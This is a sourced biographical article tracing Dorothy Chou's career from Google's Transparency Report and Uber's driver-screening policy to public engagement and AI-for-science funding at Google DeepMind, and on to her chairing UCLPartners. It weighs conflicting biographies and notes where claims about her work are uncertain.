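# Dorothy Chou's career: from Google's Transparency Report to public engagement at Google DeepMind

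## Education and early career at Google, Dropbox and Uber

Dorothy Chou is an American technology-policy and communications executive who worked at Google, Dropbox and Uber. She then joined DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014 and renamed Google DeepMind in 2023. By June 2026 she had moved to an advisory role there and was chairing UCLPartners, which connects new technology to Britain's National Health Service, according to Foresight Institute's *Dorothy Chou On How tech can earn public trust*.

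Her job titles describe different kinds of work, though they sound alike. Public policy staff at a technology company deal with governments and regulators and shape the company's position on laws that affect it. Google says its policy staff meet officials to explain the company's products and advocate for policies. Public affairs is broader because it combines policy and communications in one department. Public engagement staff involve industries, communities and public institutions in discussions of a technology, for instance by meeting with an industry that the technology is likely to disrupt.

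In 2023, Chou said on Tech'ed Up's *AI Deep Dive* that, on a good day, people in policy and public affairs translate the public interest to the company, and then help policymakers and the public work out how to make the technology serve them. The podcast's host, Niki Christoff, who had worked with her at Google and Uber, gave an example from communications. Shortly after Google bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics, Christoff turned on breakfast television and saw one of the company's engineers kicking a robot dog. She called the engineering team, who were delighted that the machine could recover its balance, but she was concerned about how the kick looked to everyone else.

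Much of the record of Chou's early career consists of short biographies published by conferences, boards and fellowships, which usually get the text from the subject. These biographies are reliable enough for employers and degrees, but claims about who built what need checking against documents from the time.

### Georgetown and Google

Chou has a B.S. in International Politics from Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, though her biographies don't give the year. According to New America, a think tank where she was later a fellow, she worked in public policy, government relations and corporate communications at Google, in Washington, D.C., and Mountain View, California. She worked on China, free expression, child safety, government surveillance, consumer privacy and information security. Several of these issues involve governments wanting the company to remove content or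 hand over information.

Her dates at Google are harder to establish. GHSA, the US association of state highway safety offices, and HRDAG, a human rights data group whose advisory board she joined in April 2026, both put her time there at seven years. Christoff recorded the podcast on her 45th birthday and worked out that she had met Chou at 29, which puts the meeting in about 2007. If they met at Google, which seems likely though neither quite said so, seven years would run to about 2014. Christoff also guessed offhand that Chou might have stayed longer than eight years. Dated documents cover a shorter period, from 25 October 2011, when Chou signed a post on Google's official blog as senior policy analyst, to 2013, when she was still speaking under that title.

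### The Transparency Report

Her biographies all single out Google's Transparency Report among her work from those years. A transparency report regularly shows how many requests a company receives from governments and others to remove content or hand over user data, and how often it complies. Google released its first version on 20 April 2010 as the Government Requests tool. In Google's *Greater transparency around government* (2010), David Drummond, then the company's chief legal officer, explained that the tool showed how many times government agencies in each country had asked Google for user data and how many times they had asked it to remove content. The figures began with July to December 2009, and Google planned to update them every six months.

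The first batch included 3,580 data requests and 123 removal requests from the United States, and Google had complied with about 80% of the removal requests, according to The Next Web's *Google Launches 'Government Request Tool' To Show Censorship Requests* (2010). Google gave no compliance rate for user data requests. Drummond wrote that the company could not yet provide one in a useful way.

The project had started small. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Google executive discusses internet transparency at Annenberg* (2012), which covered a talk Chou gave at the University of Pennsylvania that January, traced it to "20 percent time", which let Google engineers spend one day a week on company-related projects of their own design. Jon Diamond's *Event Report*, on a talk she gave there in 2013, also called it a "20% project" but described the scheme as open to employees generally.

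In September 2010 Google (2010) made the tool part of a larger site called the Transparency Report. The main addition was traffic graphs for each country and service, on a scale from 0 to 100. A sudden drop to zero could mean a cut cable or a government block, and Google hoped the graphs would help people tell which. Google gave the example of Iran, where YouTube had been inaccessible since 12 June 2009, after the disputed presidential election. Google also began counting the individual items that governments asked it to remove, since a single request can list many web addresses.

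In June 2011, Matt Braithwaite (2011) announced in *Updated and more detailed Transparency Report* that Google would start publishing the percentage of user-data requests it had complied with in whole or in part, along with governments' reasons for wanting content removed, such as defamation or hate speech. That September, in *Coding with data from our Transparency Report*, Braithwaite (2011) released the raw figures as downloadable files because the data had become too complex for a website to cover every question people might have. The files let users quickly find which Google products drew the most removal requests, which the website could not show. Web search ranked first, followed by YouTube, the social network Orkut and Blogger.

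Chou's earliest known signed post is *More data, more transparency around government requests*, from October 2011 (Chou, 2011). It added the number of users or accounts that governments had named in their requests, which matters because one request may cover a single account or dozens. Chou then used the figures to argue for modernising the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the American law on government access to user data, which was 25 years old at the time. This was ordinary policy work, in which Google used its data to support a change in the law that it wanted.

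Google added a copyright section to the report in May 2012, which Fred von Lohmann (2012), the company's senior copyright counsel, announced in Google's *Transparency for copyright removals in search*. Diamond wrote that the report had covered removal requests from copyright owners from the beginning, but Google's own posts contradict this. Drummond's launch post concerned only government agencies, and Google's *Refreshing our Transparency Report for copyright removals*, published years later, also gives the 2012 date. Diamond may have been thinking of the copies of copyright notices that Google had long sent to Chilling Effects, a nonprofit that collects them. The new section went back to July 2011 and covered far more requests than the government pages. In the month before the announcement, Google received about 1.2 million copyright requests to remove search results, on behalf of more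 than 1,000 owners.

A few weeks later, on 17 June 2012, Chou released the fifth batch of figures on government requests, covering July to December 2011, in *More transparency into government requests* (Chou, 2012). She explained that the traffic and copyright pages updated in near-real time, but people compiled the government figures by hand, so Google released them every six months. This batch was the first to separate court orders from less formal requests by government agencies. Google had complied with an average of 65% of the court orders and 47% of the informal requests.

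Informal requests predictably did worse, since a court has at least ruled before an order goes out. It is more surprising that Google complied with only 65% of court orders, declining about a third. Chou did not break the refusals down, but she gave part of the explanation that November, when she mentioned that Google sometimes received forged court orders and did not comply with those it detected. The number of refusals due to forgery is unknown.

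Percentages also cannot show what a government was trying to remove, so Chou described individual cases. Spanish regulators had asked Google to remove 270 search results linking to blogs and newspaper articles that referred to individuals and public figures, including mayors and public prosecutors. A public institution in Poland had asked it to remove links to a site that criticised the institution. Google refused both requests. Chou wrote that every batch so far had included requests to take down political speech, some of them from Western democracies that few people associate with censorship.

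Her next post, *Transparency Report* (Chou, 2012), covered the first half of 2012, when Google received 20,938 government requests for user data, concerning 34,614 accounts, and 1,791 requests to remove 17,746 pieces of content. She called the information an "isolated sliver" because Google mostly did not know what governments were asking of other technology and telecommunications companies. She made the same point in a 2013 talk, where, Diamond reported, she called the report a "numerator without a denominator". Google could count the requests it received, but nobody knew how many governments had made to all companies, so the report could not show what share of the total went to Google.

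The missing denominator weakens Chou's November 2012 conclusion that government surveillance was on the rise. Requests to Google were certainly rising, but that might also reflect growth in its number of users, or investigators shifting their attention from telephone companies to email. As a remedy, she proposed that other companies publish their figures too, and she named four that had begun to do so in the previous year: Dropbox, LinkedIn, Sonic.net and Twitter.

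### Who created the report

Later accounts give Chou more credit for Google's Transparency Report than earlier ones. According to New America's profile from her Dropbox years, she "helped launch and develop" the report. The GHSA biography from her time at Uber says she "developed the first Transparency Report". In 2026, HRDAG wrote that she "created the industry's first".

Google credits no individual on its *Transparency Report* site. Several people signed its early posts: Drummond for both 2010 announcements, Braithwaite for the two technical updates in 2011, von Lohmann for copyright, and Chou for the government data from October 2011. Braithwaite was the technical lead of a Transparency Engineering team in Chicago, so Google had engineers assigned to this work by 2011. Axios' *Google revamps hub for government data requests* (2017) named Michee Smith as project lead for a redesign.

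Outside pressure also played a part. Nicole Ozer (2010), in *Google Announces New Tool To Track Information Requests From Governments*, wrote on launch day that the American Civil Liberties Union had for years been calling on Google and other companies to disclose this kind of information. Privacy campaigners in London had discussed the plans with Google for a couple of months before the launch, according to Privacy International's *An interview with Google on government access to personal information*.

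A chief legal officer would sign an announcement like this whoever had the idea, so his signature on the blog post is weak evidence of who did the work. A project that began in 20% time probably did start well below his level, and Chou may have started it, alone or with others. But no document from 2010 connects her to the launch, the student newspaper described the 20% scheme as being for engineers, and she wrote "we" throughout her own posts. The evidence supports New America's wording, that she was one of the people who developed the report. She was also one of those who presented it in public from late 2011 to 2013. The claim that she created it comes from biographies written years later.

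The claim that Google's Transparency Report was the first of its kind is better supported. *History of Transparency Reports*, from TSPA, the professional association for people who handle online abuse and content rules, also puts Google first among internet companies, in April 2010. The number of companies said to follow the model rises across Chou's biographies, from more than 60 in GHSA's to more than 70 in The AI Summit London's from 2024 and about 90 in SXSW London's from 2025. None gives a source, but TSPA's own figure from the early 2020s is about 70, so these counts are at least plausible. TSPA dates wide adoption to 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency set off a public outcry and the number of reports grew by 367% within the year.

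### Dropbox

Chou's next employer, the file-storage company Dropbox, was one of the four she had praised for publishing figures. New America described her as a communications lead there, responsible for strategy and outreach on corporate and policy issues, while Christoff and GHSA said she headed corporate communications. Her title at Google had been in policy, but the subject matter of the two jobs evidently overlapped. She worked at Dropbox sometime between her last dated appearance at Google in 2013 and her first at Uber in May 2016.

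### Uber and drivers with criminal records

She returned to public policy when she joined the ride-hailing company Uber. An interview of 31 May 2016 with FIA (2016), the international federation of motoring clubs, gives her title as Head of Public Policy for Safety, Privacy and Security. GHSA's biography gives it as Head of Public Policy for Consumer Protection, Safety, and Self-Driving, so either her remit changed or Uber renamed the role. Asked in the interview whether regulation might put pressure on companies like Uber, Chou answered that regulations should give consumers confidence in a safe ride while remaining "innovation friendly and technology neutral". Asked how safety could keep up with Uber's growth, she said that passengers could see the car's make, model and licence plate, that Uber tracked every ride by GPS, and that ratings helped it decide who should stay on the road.

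Her biographies give most attention to a campaign to let people with low-level offences drive for Uber. Proposition 47, which California's voters passed in 2014, reduced certain nonviolent felonies to misdemeanours and let people with old convictions apply for the same reduction. *Uber Loosens Background Check Policy For California Drivers* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that Uber changed its screening in the state on 13 January 2016. The company would stop rejecting applicants with records of certain nonviolent and non-sexual offences, such as petty theft and cheque fraud. It would tell applicants rejected over a felony why they were rejected and how to seek a reduction under Proposition 47. Any conviction for a driving, sexual or violent crime would still disqualify an applicant.

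Uber was fighting a lawsuit over its background checks at the time. The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles alleged that the checks had failed to keep out registered sex offenders, identity thieves, burglars, a kidnapper and a convicted murderer, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. Whether the lawsuit caused the rule change is disputed. Christine Owens, head of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, said in her statement *On Uber's New Background Check Policy* that Uber was responding to the suit. Uber said it had approached the matter from a "social justice angle" and was not trying to expand its workforce. Kokalitcheva thought the motive unclear. Admitting more applicants with records would be unlikely to satisfy prosecutors who thought Uber's screening let too many people through, so the suit may explain the timing of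 the change better than its content.

Owens granted that parts of the new policy improved on the old one, and she did not object to hiring people with records. But she criticised Uber for offering applicants help with their convictions while arguing in federal court, in *Gillette v. Uber Technologies*, against drivers' rights under the consumer laws that govern background checks. The drivers claimed that Uber had failed to get their authorisation before checking them. Uber also had not said whether it would accept federal civil rights guidance on the use of criminal records in hiring, or the stronger 2014 San Francisco ordinance that built on it. In Owens's view, people whom Uber wrongly rejected needed a right to challenge the company, and the new policy did not give them one.

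It is uncertain how much of this was Chou's doing. The press reports of January 2016 do not mention her; Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, made the statement. The earliest dated evidence of her at the company is the FIA interview, four months later. Sullivan had said that Uber could focus on safety "before, during and after each ride", and Chou used almost the same words with FIA, but that shows only that both were repeating the company's message. HRDAG credits her only with launching a campaign with civil rights leaders on criminal justice reform, which she could have done after the screening rule had changed.

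It is also uncertain how many people became drivers because of the California change. Uber said in *Ingrid's story*, a profile of a Los Angeles driver who had been in prison, that more than 3,300 new drivers had signed up as a result. HRDAG puts the number who found work as drivers at more than 7,000. Both figures could be right if Uber's is an early count, as its description of the change as recent suggests, or if HRDAG's includes other states. However, Uber has published no count that supports the higher figure. Even 3,300 is well above what Uber had suggested in January 2016, when it said the change would affect only a small number of applicants.

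## Policy and public engagement at DeepMind

Chou joined DeepMind in about 2017, after working at Uber. The best evidence is her remark on a 2024 panel in Stockholm that she had been at the company for seven years. The investment podcast Billion Dollar Moves released the panel with a transcript. Existential Hope's *How tech can earn public trust*, a podcast notice from July 2026, lists her as having run a team there for nine years, which also suggests 2017. Both figures may be rounded, so 2016 or 2018 is possible too.

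Her first title at DeepMind is unknown. The earliest dated source that places her there is *Tapping the impact potential of Artificial Intelligence, with DeepMind’s Dorothy Chou*, an interview that the investment firm Bridges Fund Management published on 9 November 2022. That leaves about five years without a documented post. Her later biographies list no job between Uber and the DeepMind role she held when each was written.

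### Changes of title

*Can AI help save the world?*, the written version of the Bridges interview, lists Chou's job title as Head of Public Affairs. London Business School used the same job title for her at an event in 2023, and she still held it after Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain that April. *Fireside Chat*, Outset Capital's notice for an event in San Francisco, lists her as Head of Public Affairs at Google DeepMind. The hosts planned to discuss Gemini, a language model "announced earlier this week". The event was probably in May 2023, when Google announced Gemini, rather than that December, when Google launched it, because the hosts also treated the merger as news.

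By April 2024 she was leading Policy & Public Engagement, according to The AI Summit London. Billion Dollar Moves and *Angel investing insights with Dorothy Chou*, an episode of EUVC's venture capital podcast, gave her title as Director of Policy & Public Engagement. It is unclear whether the change was a promotion or only a new name for the same job.

That September, the start-up conference Slush listed her as "Head of Policy at DeepMind", but described her in the biography below as leading policy and public engagement. The shorter title was probably imprecise. Google DeepMind introduced Nicklas Lundblad as Director of Public Policy in an undated episode of its podcast. Chou was therefore not the only person there to hold a director's title in policy, though their terms may not have overlapped.

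Chou's job title stopped including policy around the time of the November 2024 US presidential election. The host of the podcast Designing with AI interviewed her before the vote and released the episode afterwards, with a biography that described her as the leader of the Public Engagement Lab. In 2025 SXSW London listed her as Director of Public Engagement. No source gives a reason for the change. Google DeepMind may have separated government policy from public engagement and put them under different directors, but the job titles are the only evidence for that.

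### Work in policy and public affairs

In the Bridges interview, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chou said her department's policy work had two priorities. The first was to close a "knowledge gap" by helping people understand what AI could do at its best and imagine the future they wanted. As an example, she mentioned a project with the London design school Central Saint Martins on what a future robot should look like. Eight of the ten designs had to do with the environment and sustainability. The second priority was to close a "participation gap" by bringing in people who had traditionally been left out, so that they could discuss how AI affected their communities. Both priorities are closer to public engagement than to lobbying, so her interests probably changed less than her later change of title suggests.

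Chou also dealt with governments. In early 2023, when DeepMind had about 1,500 staff, she travelled from London to Washington to talk to people there about AI. She recorded an interview for Tech'ed Up during the trip, and the host, Christoff, said her work ranged from communications to meetings with regulators in Europe and the United States.

Chou said she began those meetings by looking for goals that both sides shared. She assumed that policymakers, like her, wanted generative AI to be accurate, fair, harmless if possible, and "grounded", meaning that its answers are based on reliable information. They could then discuss how to give companies an incentive to meet those goals. She worried that rules written around exactly how current systems worked would be obsolete by the time they took effect.

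Chou said DeepMind was also hosting round tables with industries that AI might disrupt, to ask how each would incorporate the technology. She wanted companies to have a public mandate for AI rather than impose it. She did not name the industries or say what DeepMind had changed as a result, so the participants' influence is hard to judge.

She gave Uber as an example of how not to do it, wondering whether the company could have disrupted transport in closer partnership with the transport sector. Christoff joked that the alternative was "throwing cease and desist letters in the trash", and Chou agreed. She called government "literally your biggest user signal", because voters elect it, and said technology companies had historically not treated it as important.

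A year later, on the Billion Dollar Moves panel, she used more technical examples. She appeared with Sandro Gianella, who led policy for OpenAI in Europe and the Middle East and whom she had known for about 20 years. She said they both spent a lot of time with people who could not explain how the internet works, and that part of the job was to bring knowledge of AI into government. She criticised a rule that required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of total computation. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models.

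Chou was looking for norms that companies could adopt before regulation arrived, and she borrowed one from computer security. Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws in their products. Under a related norm, responsible disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to fix it, often 90 days, before making it public. On Tech'ed Up she had proposed a similar system for AI, in which outsiders might look for bias, for example. In Stockholm she added that some flaws in AI systems might take three more years of research to fix, so a 90-day deadline would not work for them. She said that Google DeepMind was working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and others on which norms to encourage.

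She also counted research as part of the company's approach to policy. Google DeepMind had written a taxonomy of the harms that language models might cause, and it delayed its first language model paper to release the two together. Other research dealt with whether AI built mostly in rich countries could reflect the perspectives of poorer ones, and with fairness towards groups defined by traits a system can't observe, such as sexuality. Chou said "we" throughout, as she had in her Google posts, and did not describe her own part in any of this work.

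Chou headed a department that included communications, so she also had to defend the company's choices in public. In 2023 she told Christoff that DeepMind did not believe in beta testing on the public and wanted many people to test a system rigorously before everyone could use it. She was more diplomatic in Stockholm, where Gianella sat beside her and the moderator brought up her earlier suggestion that OpenAI had released its technology too soon. She said that OpenAI could take risks that a company owned by Google could not, and that different kinds of organisation make different trade-offs.

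### The Public Engagement Lab

Little is public about the Lab. According to SXSW London, Chou worked there "to envision what artificial intelligence-enabled futures could look like", and HRDAG wrote that she helped shape how society imagines and prepares for such futures. Neither organisation named a project, a budget or a colleague. The Central Saint Martins robot project would fit the description, but it took place at least two years before the Lab's name first appears.

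Others at DeepMind also led public engagement, some of it before the Lab began. CERN's speaker biography *Vora, Ankur* lists Vora as leading DeepMind's public engagement on AI for science. He had led the public launch of the database for AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biography does not mention the Lab, so it does not establish that his work was part of the Lab's.

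More is known about Chou's own work after her title no longer included policy. She led strategy and partnerships across health, science and public institutions, and advised senior leaders on research ethics and responsible innovation, according to UCLPartners (2026). The 2023 description of her work mentioned meetings with regulators instead of partnerships. She was still associated with policy, though. The host of Designing with AI introduced her as head of the Lab but spent much of the hour on public policy, and concluded that policy work takes much the same skills as design.

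### Funding AI for science

The best-documented work of her last years as a director is in science funding. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, created a $20 million fund for universities, nonprofits and start-ups that use AI on scientific problems. Google's *We're announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund* lists five projects in health, three in food and four in biodiversity, energy and climate. UW Medicine, for instance, is mapping the least understood parts of the human genome to find the causes of rare diseases. The Innovative Genomics Institute at Berkeley is studying the microbes in cows' stomachs to reduce the methane they produce. Makerere University in Uganda is using a version of AlphaFold to study drug resistance in malaria parasites, and the Sainsbury Laboratory is using one to study disease resistance in crops. Google expects the recipients' work to lead to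 open datasets and tools for other researchers.

UCLPartners credits Chou with "a key role" in the AI for Science Fund but does not say what she did. Google's announcement does not mention her, but it names no Google staff, so the omission proves little. Nothing shows whether she proposed the fund, designed it or helped choose the recipients.

Her connection with the next round is clearer. The Google.org Impact Challenge: AI for Science offered $30 million, in partnership with Renaissance Philanthropy, which builds philanthropic funds with a fixed lifespan and a specific thesis. Google.org and Google DeepMind launched a funding strategy alongside it. Chou spoke for that strategy in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funding the Future of Science*, an interview with Tom Kalil. She also explained the thinking in its *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*, an essay she wrote with Zoë Brammer, Google DeepMind's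 strategic foresight manager, probably in early 2026. They wrote that "we have launched our second AI for Science Fund", apparently meaning the Impact Challenge. Chou was therefore at least one of the programme's public voices, and probably contributed to the strategy. Since Renaissance Philanthropy was a partner in the Challenge, neither piece is an independent account of it.

Chou and Brammer wanted funders to share the cost of a scientific project according to the risk each could bear, an arrangement called blended finance. Government and philanthropy would first pay for early research and shared infrastructure such as open datasets. Venture capital would then pay to scale up validated breakthroughs. Wealthy individuals and crowdfunding would fill gaps where the public interest and profit overlap. In the Kalil interview, Chou distinguished more sharply between the roles of government and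 philanthropy. She said governments should fund slow, foundational work that benefits everyone, including datasets and the training of scientists. In her view, philanthropists can move faster, so they should fund projects that are too applied for a research grant and too uncertain for venture capital, such as facilities for testing AI predictions.

The essay supports this by arguing that a science company often needs $5 million to $10 million just to reach a proof of concept, and that no single kind of funder is set up to provide it. It cites ARPA-E, the US government's programme for high-risk energy research, as an example. ARPA-E had put about $2.9 billion into more than 475 projects, which went on to attract more than $7.6 billion from private investors. Some of those projects might have attracted investors without public money.

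Chou and Brammer proposed that funders build a common platform showing which projects had already come through their riskiest stage with philanthropic support and were ready for other investors. They also suggested that philanthropists structure their contributions so that governments or venture firms match them. Another recommendation was to use advance market commitments, in which buyers promise to purchase a product before it exists. In 2009 governments and charities committed $1.5 billion in this way to pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries, and according to the essay, the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020.

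Their main example was AlphaFold, which DeepMind funded privately but trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers had been filling since 1971. Kalil asked what it would take to repeat that success elsewhere. Chou said AlphaFold had needed a well-defined problem with an agreed measure of progress, a lot of data, and patient researchers willing to work across disciplines. She thought funders could deliberately create those conditions in genomics, climate modelling, materials and parts of neuroscience, where much of the data exists but nobody has brought it together.

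Much of the Renaissance Philanthropy interview was about what happens after an AI system makes a prediction. A model may identify a promising drug molecule, but a laboratory still has to test it, and a single experiment can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Chou wanted experimental scientists involved before the predictions arrived, and funding to cover testing. She also proposed a shared database of negative results so that teams could learn from each other's failed experiments. She said the Impact Challenge was partly meant to show funders which problems suit AI and where predictions keep failing to turn into verified results. That would require Google.org to publish its failures along with its successes, and she acknowledged that the information would be useful only if the funders were honest about it.

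### The move to Strategic Advisor

Chou became a Strategic Advisor at Google DeepMind between February and June 2026. When UCLPartners announced her appointment as chair on 11 February, it wrote that she was "currently Director of Public Engagement". By 22 June, its profile described her as a Strategic Advisor and "formerly" Director. HRDAG, whose advisory board she joined in April, still described her as leading the Public Engagement Lab, which would narrow the move to between April and June. But event and board biographies often go out of date (SXSW London still called her Director of Public Engagement in July), so the wider range is safer. None of these organisations explains why she moved or how much work the advisory role involves.

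In a later interview with Existential Hope, Chou asked why investment in biotech was shrinking after Google DeepMind had won a Nobel Prize for AI in biology, and proposed blended finance as a remedy. She also warned that AI companies were about to repeat a mistake the biotech industry had made in engaging the public.

Existential Hope wrote in its notice for the interview that Chou "ran Google DeepMind’s Public Engagement Lab for nine years". Foresight Institute used almost the same words for the same episode, so its notice is hardly separate evidence. Nine years fits her whole time at the company rather than her time at the Lab. She was Head of Public Affairs in 2022 and 2023 and led Policy & Public Engagement for much of 2024, and her biographies do not mention the Lab until about November 2024. She may have led similar work under another name, but the record supports only about a year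 and a half as head of the Lab. Existential Hope's notice probably combines her last full-time job with her total years at DeepMind.

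## Study, investing and board roles outside her main jobs

Chou's earliest known outside post was an adjunct fellowship at the Open Technology Institute, New America's technology-policy programme. She held it while she worked at Dropbox, according to her New America profile, and was still a fellow after she moved to Uber, according to GHSA. By 2026, HRDAG was describing her as a former fellow. None of these sources gives the dates of the fellowship or mentions anything she wrote or organised there. The institute presumably wanted her because of her work on surveillance and privacy at Google.

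### Simply Secure

Chou was also a founding board member of Simply Secure, a nonprofit that aimed to make open-source security tools easier to use. Dropbox, Google and the Open Technology Fund, which supports internet freedom projects, backed its launch in September 2014. Chou worked for both Dropbox and Google during her career, but the sources don't show whether either company put her forward for the board.

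The backers thought good security tools already existed but too few people used them. In the launch announcement on Business Wire, they blamed tools that were inconvenient or confusing. Even two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, was not widely used. They thought the need was especially clear after a recent leak of celebrities' private photos and Snowden's disclosures. Dropbox made a similar point in *Keeping your stuff safe, simply* (2014), saying its customers might find it confusing to work out which extra steps to take.

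Simply Secure planned to support existing security projects rather than compete with them. According to its *why hello world*, it would offer them help with usability and programming, contact with users, and introductions to funders. It also planned public audits of the projects' interfaces and code to check their claims about security and ease of use, and promised to publish its own methods so that others could copy them.

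According to HRDAG's biography, Chou was a founding board member, which does not necessarily make her a founder. In *transition time*, written as she stepped down as the first executive director, Sara Sinclair Brody traced the idea for the organization to "Meredith and Ben", who wanted to make encrypted chat and email usable for people who weren't experts. Meredith is presumably Meredith Whittaker, then Google's open source research lead, who spoke for the company in the launch announcement. Whittaker praised the "exceptional board" in that announcement, but it does not mention Chou. GHSA's biography confirms only that Chou was a director during her Uber years, not that she was on the first board.

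Simply Secure later changed its name to Superbloom. HRDAG refers to Chou's seat in the past tense, so she had left by April 2026, but the year she left is unknown.

### The Oxford degree

By 2024 Chou was studying for a master's degree at the University of Oxford while working at Google DeepMind. In April of that year, the AI Summit London wrote that she was "completing" a Master's in Bioethics, and Slush gave the same subject in September. In 2025 SXSW London called it a Master's in Practical Ethics and said it was still in progress. HRDAG's April 2026 biography is the first to list a finished degree, an MSt (Master of Studies) in Practical Ethics.

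The two names could easily describe the same course, though she may have switched. Practical ethics includes bioethics, which deals with moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, so a student who concentrated on medicine might use either name.

The biographies suggest that she finished between mid-2025 and April 2026. She could have finished earlier if the 2025 biography was out of date, and the word "completing" in April 2024 suggests she was already near the end.

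### Angel investing and venture capital

The 2024 biographies also describe Chou as an angel investor with Atomico, a European venture capital firm. Angel investors are individuals who put money, usually their own, into very young companies, so "with Atomico" could mean that the firm supplied some of the money or only that she invested alongside it.

In her EUVC interview, Chou described how she began investing with the venture investors Tom Wilson of Seedcamp and Anthony Danon of Cocoa. She said her jobs at large technology companies had shaped her investment strategy. She wanted to back founders from underrepresented groups and thought venture capital needed systemic change. The longest chapter of the interview, almost ten minutes, is about backing such founders.

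An early chapter of the interview covers why women's health is difficult to invest in. Another is called "The Power of Public Procurement", so she evidently thought government purchasing could matter to start-ups. She also discussed what EUVC calls "relational competence", probably meaning how well founders build and keep relationships. EUVC's notice lists chapters on her first investment and her successes but does not name the companies.

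By 2025 Chou had a second position in venture capital, at Ada Ventures. SXSW London described her as a "Venture Partner and angel investor" with Ada and Atomico, without saying which title went with which firm. A venture partner finds companies for a venture capital firm or advises on them, often part-time, but does not run the fund. F4 Fund's investor directory lists Chou as Ada's venture partner for AI, alongside specialists in healthcare, community and talent. That fits the 2024 biographies, which connected her angel investing only with Atomico.

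Ada invests at the pre-seed and seed stages, when a company is raising its first outside money. According to On Purpose's *Ada Ventures*, the firm wants to open venture capital to people whose businesses serve customers that other venture-backed companies neglect. Chou's stated focus, in the biography that Foresight Institute also published, is on "historically excluded founders" who open up undervalued markets. The two aims overlap, but a founder from a privileged background who builds a company for neglected customers could meet Ada's description without meeting Chou's.

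SXSW London put Chou in its venture capital track in 2025, so the conference evidently saw her investing as more than a private sideline.

The only totals come from HRDAG, which reports that as of 2026 she had backed more than 40 early-stage companies as an angel and was a limited partner in seven venture capital funds in Europe and the United States. A limited partner puts money into a fund and leaves its managers to choose the companies, so the 40 companies are better evidence of how she chose founders than the seven funds are. HRDAG does not say how much she invested or name the companies or funds, so outsiders cannot check how many of the companies have the kind of founders she wanted to support. It also does not mention Atomico or Ada, so it is unclear whether she still had roles with them in 2026.

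### Arts and human rights boards

In 2024 Chou was on the development board of the Young Vic, a London theatre. A development board usually helps a charity raise money. It is separate from the trustees, who control the charity's work and management. The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE YOUNG VIC COMPANY* lists 12 trustees. Chou's biographies from 2025 and 2026 no longer mention the theatre. She may have left the board, or the role may have been left out to make room for newer ones.

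She has since joined the board of Rhizome, a digital arts nonprofit in New York. The artist Mark Tribe founded it in 1996, and it has been affiliated with the New Museum since 2003. Rhizome commissions new work, brings artists and technologists together, and preserves digital art, which can stop working as software and hardware change. In May 2026, Rhizome and the Mozilla Foundation (2026) previewed eight works by artists and creative technologists who question AI and other current technology. The preview ran alongside 7x7, Rhizome's annual event for collaborations between art and technology.

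HRDAG is the only source for Chou's seat on Rhizome's board, and it gives no starting date. An older Rhizome board list includes Tracy Chou, a different person, but not Dorothy, who probably joined later.

Chou joined the advisory board of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) in April 2026. The group analyses data on human rights abuses and has worked with partners on five continents. Truth commissions, international criminal tribunals and human rights organisations have used its work. HRDAG does not say what its advisers do or why it chose Chou, though its biography of her opens by describing her as a long-time advocate for transparency and equity in technology.

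### Chair of UCLPartners

Her most senior outside role is chair of UCLPartners, which announced her appointment on 11 February 2026. She was due to start at the end of that month. Saxton Bampfylde, an executive search firm that presumably handled the recruitment, published much the same announcement.

UCLPartners is a partnership of more than 40 universities and National Health Service organisations, with a central team in a not-for-profit company. It covers more than six million people in north-east and north-central London and parts of Hertfordshire, Bedfordshire and Essex, according to the NHS Leadership Academy's *Academic Health Science Networks*. Queen Mary University of London, a member, says the partnership includes more than 100,000 clinicians and academics. Most of them probably work for the member organisations rather than for UCLPartners itself, which Chou chairs.

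The central team works to get inventions into routine use. It helps clinicians at member hospitals develop their own ideas, and helps companies test products in the NHS and then spread them. It also evaluates new methods and helps hospitals redesign how they treat patients.

The partnership's work can affect where patients go for treatment. It helped bring together specialist services in heart disease, pancreatic surgery, neurosurgery and blood disorders across three large London hospital groups: Barts Health, the Royal Free and University College London Hospitals. UCLPartners (2025) called this the largest reorganisation of specialist services in the UK.

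Chou succeeded Dominic Dodd, who had been on the board since UCLPartners began in 2009 and had chaired it for two years. Dodd announced his departure in August 2025 and left at the end of September. Shane DeGaris, the chief executive of Barts Health, then served as interim chair until Chou took over.

Dodd had worked within the health service, chairing the Royal Free, the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital and then an alliance of NHS trusts in north-central London that merged with UCLPartners in 2023. None of Chou's biographies lists a job in the NHS. Her closest experience was at Google DeepMind, where she led partnerships in health and other fields. The statements UCLPartners published with her appointment suggest it wanted a different background this time. DeGaris praised her "technical expertise", and Chris Laing, the chief executive, mentioned her experience in technology and public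 engagement.

Laing, a kidney specialist who held senior posts at the Royal Free, spent five years as a senior clinical adviser to DeepMind and Google Health, according to UCLPartners. He and Chou may have overlapped there, but nothing shows whether they worked together or whether he helped choose her.

As chair, Chou is supposed to drive the organisation's strategy and strengthen its partnerships, networks and influence in healthcare, life sciences and health technology. The chief executive normally handles day-to-day management. As an example of the chair's influence, Laing credited Dodd with a significant role, during his time in the post, in shaping the government's life science plans and its proposals for innovation in the NHS's ten-year plan. This work is close to the policy work Chou had done for technology companies, though she would now deal with government on behalf of hospitals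 and universities.

She took over an organisation that had recently narrowed its focus to fewer, larger programmes, including remote coaching to keep people well at home and new ways of organising eye care. In her statement, she said there was a need to "rethink how innovation reaches the frontline" and to build systems that work in practice and last. She announced no programmes or targets of her own.

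UCLPartners has since published work on the same problem. *New IGNITE report sets out system readiness test for health leaders* (Katie Harrison, October 2026) presents questions for deciding whether to adopt, expand, pause, redesign or stop using an innovation. The questions came out of that year's IGNITE Health Innovation Summit, which UCLPartners runs with University College London.

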